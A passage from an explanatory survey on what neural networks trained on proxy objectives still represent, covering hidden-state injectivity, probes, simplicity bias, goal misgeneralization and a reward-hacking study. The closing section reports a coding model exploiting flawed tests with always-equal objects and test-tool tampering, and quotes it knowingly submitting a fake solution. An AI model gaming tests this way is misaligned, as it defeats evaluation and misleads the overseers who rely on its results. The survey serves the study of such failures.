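The proof assumes random starting parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, step sizes between 0 and 1, smooth activation functions, and exact real arithmetic. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the theory doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training. Someone could also deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same internal code. The theorem doesn't cover image classifiers like those trained on Waterbirds, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

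### Looking for collisions

The theorem doesn't establish how far apart two states are, and computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in six pretrained models, using 100,000 prompts drawn from web pages, encyclopedia articles, code and other text. They found none among about 5 billion pairs. They also extended each of the ten prompts with the closest states by every token in the vocabulary, and found no collisions among the resulting pairs, of which there were more than 343 billion per model.

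Storing the models' parameters with only 4 bits each caused no collisions either. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states instead, there were no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the states can merge them directly, whereas rounding the parameters only produces a slightly different model.

Some long prompts can also produce nearly identical final states. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that when two sequences differ only in how often the last token repeats, their final states can become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. The proof assumes that information about a token's position fades with distance. At the low precision that many language models use, the states become indistinguishable. In a related test, Google's Gemini 1.5 was asked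 for the last digit of a long run of ones ending in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the sequence was about 300 digits long.

Apart from such cases, the last-token state almost never strictly loses a distinction that the prompt contains. If the task description and program in the prompt together determine whether the program is correct, then the state also determines C, even if training rewarded only passing the tests. Such a model cannot have the two-valued minimal representation of T, although its states may lie very close to one.

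### Getting the text back

If every prompt has its own state, someone who has the state and the model can in principle recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, does this using the hidden states at all token positions in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token fixed and finds the second token the same way. Recovering a prompt of n tokens takes at most n times the vocabulary size in trials. SipIt uses gradients to try likely candidates first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour.

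Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, use a slower method that searches over continuous values and chooses an actual token only at the end. On ten-token texts from the web, it recovered 66.9% exactly with its standard settings and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidate tokens. Most of the errors with the standard settings were therefore due to the limited search rather than missing information. SipIt recovered every text in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

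Noise can prevent recovery. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a network that recovered 94% of GPT-2 text openings exactly from clean hidden states, but none after Bell added suitably shaped noise to those states. Injectivity applies to the exact states, and a noisy copy can contain less information.

Recovery is also much harder from the last token's state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct whole texts from that state, with training limited to about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor. For the pretrained language models Llama and Qwen, the decoders recovered about 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5 to 6% in 512-token texts. Badger also trained a network specifically to store its input in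 a single vector, from which a decoder recovered 92% of the tokens in 512-token texts. A single vector can therefore hold most of such a text in recoverable form, but training to predict the next token does little to make a model store it that way.

Badger describes the language models' states as containing little information about the input, while Nikolaou and colleagues describe them as lossless. These descriptions are compatible because Badger counts only information that a decoder can learn to extract within a fixed budget.

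Recovering the exact prompt from a hidden state has limited value for overseers, because they normally have the prompt already. A hidden state is more useful if the model has already done some of the computation needed to find the fault, so that a simple probe can read the result.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues calculate usable information for a chosen class V of readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader f receives x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the class is

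H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over readers f in V.

If H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers who see nothing, the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The class V must allow a reader to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose half of all tasks ask for the largest number in a list and half ask for the smallest. Independently, half of the programs return the largest and half return the smallest. A program is correct when it returns the number the task asked for. One layer of a model records the request as a and the program's behaviour as b, each 0 or 1. Together, a and b determine correctness, C, so their mutual information with C is 1 bit. Neither predicts C alone, and a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the two, can do no better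 than give every program a 50% chance of being correct, because the correct cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1) while the wrong ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The information usable by a linear probe is therefore zero.

If the next layer computes whether a and b match and stores the answer as a third number, a linear probe can read C directly. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information remains at 1 bit. The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, because the extra layer added no information about the input and only performed a computation that the linear probe could not. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to the way a classifier learns more easily from a language model's representations than from raw counts of word sequences.

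The choice of V matters because a powerful enough reader can find almost anything in an injective network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers match the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, change those states, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even language models with random parameters perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple grammatical task. As training progressed, a simpler matching was enough, which fits the idea that training makes information more usable.

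A model's own output head can also fail to use information that is present in the hidden states. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Early in training, a linear probe could detect from the hidden state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. On ordinary text, too, the early head didn't make full use of the information in the hidden states. For hidden states from training step 256 of one model, replacing the head with the one from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.5 nats.

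*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of available information that reaches the output as the output's mutual information with the right answer divided by the hidden state's. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 630 are correct and pass, 70 are wrong but pass, and 300 are wrong and fail. If a language model's state determines whether a program is correct (C) but its output reports only whether it passes (T), the ratio is 0.62/0.95, or about 65%, even though the output uses none of the information that separates the 70 from the 630.

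As with mutual information, what matters is the gain once T is known. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of usable information that measures it:

I_V(h(X) → C | T) = H_V(C | T) − H_V(C | T, h(X)).

For the 1,000 programs, the unrestricted version of this quantity is 0.33 bits for any state that determines C. The version for linear probes could be anywhere from zero to 0.33 bits. A value of zero would mean that the distinction is present but suppressed for linear probes.

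### Facts that were never in the input

Injectivity preserves differences between prompts, so it cannot help when the prompts are identical. Suppose two companies give a coding model the same task and the same program, which calls a function that each company defines in its own private library. The function sorts its results in only one of the libraries, and the program is correct only at that company. If the prompt doesn't include the library's code, the model computes the same hidden state in both cases, and no reader can recover the difference from it.

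The same applies to a model that reviews another agent's log, if the log is identical whether the agent hid a failed CUDA installation or stopped early. A hidden state at the end of the task description also contains nothing about the particular program that follows, so an overseer has to read a state from after the program to learn whether it is faulty.

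## Which features gradient training suppresses

If a model's outputs don't determine what its representation keeps, the training procedure may, since it has a bias even when developers impose no restrictions. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) began a line of controlled experiments on this bias with *What shapes feature representations?* They generated their own data, so they knew which input features predicted the label and how reliably.

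### Shape, texture and colour

Each image in Hermann and Lampinen's main dataset shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. They trained two standard image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the images by one of these features while the other two varied independently of the label. They then froze each network and trained linear probes to read all three features from its upper layers. They also probed untrained networks with random weights, to separate the effect of training from what was readable at the start.

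Probes could decode a lot about the images before any training. On the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, they identified colour perfectly, shape less well, and texture least well. In a second dataset, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.

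Training made the target feature easier for probes to decode, unless they could already decode it perfectly. It made the irrelevant features harder to decode than in the untrained network, though probes still did better than chance. Training therefore partly suppressed the irrelevant features. A minimal representation for classifying shapes would contain no information about colour, and training moved the networks part of the way towards one. In AlexNet, the irrelevant features became harder to decode at each successive layer.

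### When two features predict the same label

In the next experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could classify the training images by shape or by colour. If the developers want it to use shape, colour is the proxy and a red trapezoid is a distinguishing input. The network's training data contained no such images, but Hermann and Lampinen included them when they trained and tested the probes.

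When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was much easier to read from the trained networks, and when shape and texture both did, shape was easier. This held for both architectures, and the features ranked in the same order in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the harder feature less readable than it had been before. In AlexNet, this happened to shape in two of the three layers tested when it was paired with colour, although shape predicted every label correctly.

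If the developers had wanted the network to use colour, training would have favoured the intended feature. Training favours the feature that is easier for the network to compute, so based on these results, it should suppress the intended objective only when that objective is harder to compute than the proxy. It is unclear whether being correct (C) is harder for a network to compute than passing the tests (T). A computer can easily run a set of tests, but predicting the result from a program's text may be as hard for a network as finding the bug.

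Hermann and Lampinen also tested cases where one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched the label only some of the time. Training generally left the second feature no more readable than in the untrained network, and often less. This effect was about the same at every match rate below 90%. At 90%, the second feature became slightly more readable than before training.

### An easy feature against a more reliable one

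The results so far concern features that the network could drop without making more errors in training. Hermann and Lampinen also tested a feature that the network needed. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first half contained an easy feature, which a network could compute with a weighted sum. The hard feature depended on whether two digits in the second half differed, which no weighted sum can detect. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one matched it from 50% to 100%.

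When the easy feature was unreliable, the network relied on the hard one. But when the easy feature was 80% reliable, the network already relied more on it than on the hard feature, which was 90% reliable.

The errors in the two features were independent, so the features disagreed on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of the examples. The hard feature was right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, so the best guess always follows it. A representation without the hard feature, which training suppressed here, is therefore not sufficient for the task.

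Linear probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Hermann and Lampinen then trained nonlinear probes on 2,048 examples, eight times as many as the network had trained on. These did only slightly better than linear probes trained on the same examples. A probe could still recover a single input digit about 80% of the time, even from a half of the input whose feature did not predict the label. If the errors in two such readings are independent, combining them gives the correct value of the hard feature only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

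A larger probe with more data might have found the hard feature, but an overseer using a probe like this one would have learned little. The experiment was also small, with a five-layer network and 256 training examples.

### Why the easy feature wins

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simpler if a classifier can use it with fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary. If a straight line separates the positive and negative examples, one piece is enough. If they alternate in bands, the classifier needs more. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to find solutions that use simple features.

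They prove that this bias can be extreme in a network with one hidden layer. Suppose a linear feature and a feature with three bands both predict the label perfectly. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded feature, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the banded feature barely move from their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general definition of the bias for networks of this kind.

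In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained a network on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the class. Scrambling the 249 complex features did not affect how well the network separated the classes, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to guessing. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. These tests show which features the output depends on, but not which ones the representation contains.

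Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation for why learning one feature stops a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory for networks trained with log loss. With two classes, each training example changes the parameters in proportion to an error signal, 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. At the start, p and the error signal are both about 0.5, and the network can learn both features. It learns the easy feature faster, which raises p. Once p reaches 0.98, the error signal is only 0.02, so the network learns the hard feature, which depends on the same signal, about 25 times more slowly.

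*Gradient Starvation* gives the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, it stops making errors on the book, so it has nothing left to learn chess from.

The formal definition looks at the end of training. Let zⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature j, and let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the data. Feature i starves feature j if

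dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature i leads to a weaker response to feature j. The accompanying theorem says that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when their learning is coupled. It assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

If overconfidence in the easy feature causes starvation, penalising large outputs should help the network learn the hard one. *Gradient Starvation* reports a test of this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Few of the blond people in the training data were men, so gender was a misleading clue. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the penalty had four settings that needed tuning.

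### Why a few distinguishing inputs matter

Starvation is less complete if the two features sometimes disagree. Suppose the hard feature is always right and the easy one is right 99% of the time. A network that uses only the easy feature does best by giving its answers a probability of 0.99. The error signal is then 0.01 on 99% of the examples and 0.99 on the other 1%, which averages about 0.02. All of this signal strengthens the hard feature, so the network continues to learn it, though at a twenty-fifth of the initial rate. If the features never disagree, the probability can approach 1 and the signal can approach zero.

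Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) report experiments in *Complexity Matters* that fit this account. They trained small networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, with a reliable feature and a simpler one that usually agreed with it. The simpler feature slowed the learning of the reliable one, and the delay grew sharply once the two agreed often enough. But even when the two features agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the reliable one perfectly.

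Shah and colleagues got a less favourable result with a fixed training set. Their simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex features were always right, but the networks never learned the complex ones. Memorisation is a likely reason. The networks classified at least 98% of training examples correctly but only about 95% of test examples, so they had fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not generalise. An exception provides little error signal once a network has memorised it, whereas a network that always receives fresh examples cannot memorise the exceptions.

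### Collapse within a class

Gradient starvation can explain why a network never learns a hard feature, but not why shape became harder to decode after training than it was under random weights. To cause that decline, training must also shrink differences that were already present in the untrained network.

Neural collapse is an extreme form of such shrinking. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image datasets, and kept training them long after they classified nearly every training image correctly. The last-layer representations of images in the same class converged towards their class average, while the class averages moved towards equal distances from one another.

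If collapse were complete, the last-layer representation of a training image would encode only the image's class, like the minimal representation that records only a program's test result.

Collapse would also help explain the shape and colour results. In a network trained to classify colours, pulling together red images of different shapes shrinks the differences between shapes. Hermann and Lampinen did not measure collapse, so this is a conjecture about their networks.

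Measurements of collapse on training images may exaggerate what a network loses on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse did not carry over to test images. Even on training images, the small differences that remain can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a standard photograph dataset in pairs, giving aeroplanes and dogs, for instance, the same label. They trained a network on the five merged labels until its representations had collapsed into five clusters.

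Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which corresponded to the original classes. Yang and colleagues separated these with a clustering algorithm that did not use the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier identified the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels from the start. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

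However, aeroplanes and dogs look very different. When Yang and colleagues used natural groupings instead, the network separated only some of the subclasses. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but still separated buses from bicycles. The structure also depended on the architecture, and one of the three they tried did not show it. The faulty list program may differ from a correct one only in its starting value, which makes the pair more like a crab and a lobster than an aeroplane and a dog.

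### Retraining only the last layer

The best-known evidence that suppression is often mild comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a misleading feature, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. They then froze the representation and replaced the head with a new linear one, trained on a small, balanced set in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label.

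| Dataset | What the network predicts | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | how two sentences are related | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

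Since only the head changed, the representation must already have held the information about the bird in a form that a linear head could read, and the original head had given too much weight to the background. The change also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, with the groups weighted as in the training data, because the background is a useful clue when it usually matches the bird.

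In a more severe test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed every training image in which the background didn't match the bird. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 38.4%. But the same network was 94% accurate on the worse of the two kinds of bird when the birds were shown on a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but a misleading background often led it to the wrong answer.

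Qiu and colleagues suggest why retraining works. In their small networks, separate groups of neurons learned the reliable feature and the misleading one. The neurons for the misleading feature kept it even after the network had learned the reliable one. A new head improves the predictions mainly by giving those neurons less weight.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups, but the retrained models remained susceptible to misleading features.

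### Why the findings differ

Pretraining accounts for much of the difference between Waterbirds and the experiments with shapes. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a new head on balanced data to a network trained only on ImageNet, a large general image collection. This reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the representation on Waterbirds first raised accuracy to 92.9%. For a larger network with more pretraining, accuracy was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it.

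Most of the information about birds was therefore present before the network was trained on the misleading backgrounds. Networks that started from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds, though the gap was smaller on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well networks learn features. Waterbirds provides better evidence that further training on a proxy can leave existing knowledge in place. This is more relevant to language models, because developers train them on large amounts of text before applying any reward.

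Pretraining is not the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues also found usable features in some networks trained from random weights. As in the experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always indicated the same class in training, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new head could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. When the halves disagreed in 1% of the training images, a new head did almost as well on the vehicles as a network trained on the vehicles alone.

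| Experiment | Starting weights | How often the features agree in training | Can a probe or new head read the harder feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape (Hermann and Lampinen) | random | 100% | partly, in some layers less well than before training |
| Easy and hard binary features (Hermann and Lampinen) | random | 50–90% | reliably only when the network uses it |
| Digit and clothing (Kirichenko and colleagues) | random | 100% | yes |
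| Digit and vehicle (Kirichenko and colleagues) | random | 100% | not with high accuracy |
| Digit and vehicle (Kirichenko and colleagues) | random | 99% | yes |
| Waterbirds (Kirichenko and colleagues) | pretrained | 95% | yes |

The binary-feature experiment doesn't fit the simple rule that networks still learn the harder feature if the two features occasionally disagree. This may be because, unlike the other experiments, it used a tiny training set, which makes memorisation easy, and a hard feature that was itself wrong 10% of the time, so learning it helped less. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks can suppress predictive features in constructed examples like this one, but argue that this is uncommon in practical image and text problems.

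The result also depends on the layer probed. Irrelevant features became harder to decode towards the end of AlexNet, so a probe on the last layer can fail where one on an earlier layer would succeed. Retraining the head tests only the representation that feeds into it.

### Do networks compress as they train?

These experiments bear on an older dispute about whether training discards information about the input that the task does not need. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that networks do this in a compression phase, after they have fit their labels. If so, ordinary training would approach the information bottleneck's trade-off even without a term for it in the loss. In 2019, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed that compression happens in general. They found a compression phase in networks whose activation functions flatten at both ends, but not in networks with the more common ReLU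 function, which flattens at only one end.

Compression is hard to measure, partly because the result depends on the resolution researchers choose. If a network adds no noise and never gives two inputs exactly the same representation, the mutual information between input and representation, I(X; h(X)), equals the input's entropy, H(X), before and after training, however tightly the representations cluster. To get a measure that can change, researchers round the activations or add noise. Rounding puts activations at the flat ends of the activation function into the same few bins, which registers as compression.

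Hermann and Lampinen describe a disagreement over whether networks suppress irrelevant information or just ignore it. Their results fall in between, since training made irrelevant features harder to read without removing them. Sevetlidis's Waterbirds comparison also suggests that ordinary training compresses only moderately, since adding a bottleneck reduced the effective rank much further.

The total amount of compression also doesn't show whether a coding model loses information about correctness, because the model might discard only details such as variable names and formatting.

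### Features that take up little of the representation

More recent work shows that a hard feature can account for little of the variation in a network's hidden layer even when the network computes it reliably. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). In one experiment, a network had to report an easy feature and a hard one as separate outputs, and it had enough training data to get both right on every test example. The head classified each feature in the same way, using a linear boundary in the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

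Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the representation. This order explains part of the gap between easy and hard features, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To detect whether two binary digits differ, it can use one unit that responds when either is 1 and another that responds when both are. It can also use a separate unit for each of the two combinations in which they differ. A large network may mix these methods, which spreads the feature over many directions. Transformers and convolutional image networks showed similar biases.

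These networks had to report the hard feature, whereas Hermann and Lampinen had mostly studied networks that didn't need it. Researchers often inspect a representation by plotting the few directions in which it varies most. For the network with two outputs, such a plot showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one, although the network reported both without error. Similarly, if some of a coding model's training tasks depend on whether a program is correct, the model may compute correctness reliably but devote little of its representation to it.

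## What agents and language models trained on proxies still represent

Agents choose actions, while image classifiers only label their inputs. Researchers can therefore also see which objective an agent's behaviour serves when the proxy and the intended objective call for different actions. The first detailed studies used small game-playing agents.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The designers wanted the agents to get the coin and rewarded them for it, but the rewards were equally consistent with the goal of getting to the end of the level.

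When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. (This became much less common if even 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.)

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent still represents the coin. These agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the estimate. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin.

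The actor had learned a different proxy from the critic. Langosco and colleagues altered the final wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The goals "move right", "get to the wall" and "get the coin" had all fitted the training levels.

The critic's output didn't depend on the coin, but a head may not use all of h(x), and one result suggests that h(x) did contain information about the coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a moved coin less often than they would have if they couldn't see it. Their behaviour therefore depended slightly on the coin, which would be impossible if h(x) contained nothing about it.

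Attribution to features in a hidden layer gives mixed evidence about whether the agent still represents the coin. On ordinary levels, one feature in a middle layer responds to coins and raises the critic's estimate. On levels with a moved coin, the same tools find only features that respond to coins along with other things, such as saw blades, and the estimate rises far more when the agent nears the wall. However, the agent in that comparison was trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the altered levels were unfamiliar in other ways too. The analysis also selected the most influential features on the altered levels, so it could have missed a coin feature that was still active but less influential. If the coin did influence the estimate less, either the early layers detected it less well, which would be suppression, or the later layers made less use of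 it, which would leave it readable but largely unused.

Which proxy an agent learns depends on its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers also favoured colour over shape.

### An agent that tracked the cheese

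*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested the mouse with cheese placed anywhere in the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time and usually went to the corner otherwise. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

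About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a coarse map of the maze. In eleven channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the mouse used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. The mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

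Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at this point in the network could also redirect the mouse. It often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse more reliably than any of these edits, which suggests that the network also encodes the cheese's position outside the eleven channels.

The position of the cheese was therefore in h(x) and affected the output, but it didn't reliably determine where the mouse went. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where some channels push the mouse in a particular direction. In mazes like those in training, when the "up" channel had a strong signal at a fork, the cheese was up 99.5% of the time. When the cheese was outside its usual block, that figure fell to 39% because the signal often pointed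 to the corner, but the mouse still went up 95% of the time. In a test with the cheese at the bottom right, switching the channel off raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. Someone who read only the "up" channel would often be wrong about where the cheese was, even though channels in the middle of the network marked its position.

Differences in training may explain why the mouse's network represents the cheese more clearly than the CoinRun agent's network represents the coin. The CoinRun agent could collect every coin by running right, but the mouse couldn't find every piece of cheese by going to the corner. In training, the cheese was sometimes away from the corner, though always within the block, so the mouse had to represent where in the block it was. The same channels also responded to cheese elsewhere in the maze, probably because a convolutional network applies the same detector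 at every position.

However, a network can represent a goal's location without dedicated channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work to several targets and finds that the network selects among them by spatial gating. Strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest, and these activations become much more positive as the agent collects the targets there.

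### A coding model and a flawed set of tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report the experiment closest to the coding example in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained language models on programming-contest problems and measured what the models learned about a flawed set of tests before the models began to exploit it. Most of their results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on large amounts of code. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed in this incomplete set. A complete set, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked. The model saw only the problem statement.

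The incomplete tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it always matches the right answer. It could also end the test run early or use a configuration file to interfere with the testing tool. Beigi and colleagues call a program a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

During training, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By then, about 65% of the programs were hacks. Programs that passed the incomplete tests and partly worked became more common first, and hacks later replaced them.

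These scores alone don't show whether the model still distinguishes passing the tests from being correct. Beigi and colleagues looked for three abilities that would show it does: judging whether a program solves the task, predicting whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and explaining how it could pass without solving the task. They call the combination PRIME, after the paper's title, and measured it in three ways.

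In the first method, two other language models scored the reasoning the model wrote while it worked on each problem. In the second, the model was shown a task and a finished program, without test results, and asked directly about each ability. The same two scoring models rated its answers from 0 to 5.

For the third method, Beigi and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each question, before it began to answer. For each ability, they took the average state before answers that scored 4 or 5 and subtracted the average state before answers that scored 0 or 1. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new state's position along it predicts how the answer will score. The table gives accuracy as AUROC, the same kind of ranking score used for the smile detector's probes, so guessing would give 0.5.

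| Ability | Accuracy of the activation reading | Step at which it appeared in activations | Step at which it appeared in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing correctness | 0.86 | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the test result | 0.90 | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 0.85 | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began only at about step 164. The model's written reasoning revealed less than its answers to direct questions, and omitted about a third of the exploit explanations in those answers.

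The answers also helped predict later hacking. Some checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) hacked less than 5% of the time but could often assess and explain hacks when asked. Twenty training steps later, these models hacked 37% of the time. Models from checkpoints that already hacked 15 to 30% of the time but gave weaker answers hacked only 25% of the time after the same number of steps.

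Beigi and colleagues also tracked the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, the reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions and described 11% as incorrect. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and described 74% as incorrect. In one example from step 140, the model wrote that its program only faked equality and did not sort the list, then added, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

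### What the activation readings measure

On this evidence, training on the proxy sharpened the distinction between passing and being correct. But the accuracy figures measure something narrower than the probe for correctness described at the start, which needs labels from an independent check of each program. Here the labels come from the model's own answers. Judges scored how clearly those answers assessed a program, not whether the assessment was right, so a clear, well-argued mistake could score 5. The 0.86 accuracy therefore means that the activations predict whether the model is about to give a clear verdict.

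The rise from 11% to 74% is better evidence about correctness because every program in that collection was a hack, so "incorrect" was always the right verdict. But a model that had become more suspicious of all programs would show the same rise. The explanations of exploits are evidence against this, since a model is unlikely to identify the particular loophole a program uses through suspicion alone.

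The timing of the activation signal is also uncertain. Beigi and colleagues calculated the directions at step 200 and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so a low reading at step 20 could mean that the information was hard to extract or lay in a different direction. Transformers almost never give two different prompts the same state, so the information was probably there in the strict sense all along, and training made it easier to read.

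The hacks are also obvious. An object that equals everything is clearly not a sorted list, whereas the faulty list program is a real attempt at the task with one wrong starting value. A model could always recognise the first kind of failure and still miss the second.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by removing all three directions from its activations. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed control directions, while accuracy on coding without an evaluator barely changed (0.61 to 0.59). Programs that passed the incomplete tests and partly worked also became less common, and ordinary failures increased, so the removal affected how the model fits programs to tests in general. The result still suggests a case different from those in which the distinction is absent, suppressed or unused. Here, the model's information about the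 gap between the tests and the task was readable and affected the output, but it helped the model satisfy the proxy.

### Changing the reward

At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model. The last column of the table shows how often the model's answers about known hacks scored at least 4 for all three abilities.

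| Reward after step 180 | Hacks among new programs | Known hacks recognised and explained |
|---|---|---|
| (at the switch) | 40% | 74% |
| Incomplete tests, as before | rising towards 65% | 78% |
| Complete tests | 3% | 71% |
| Random numbers | 4–7% | about 15% |

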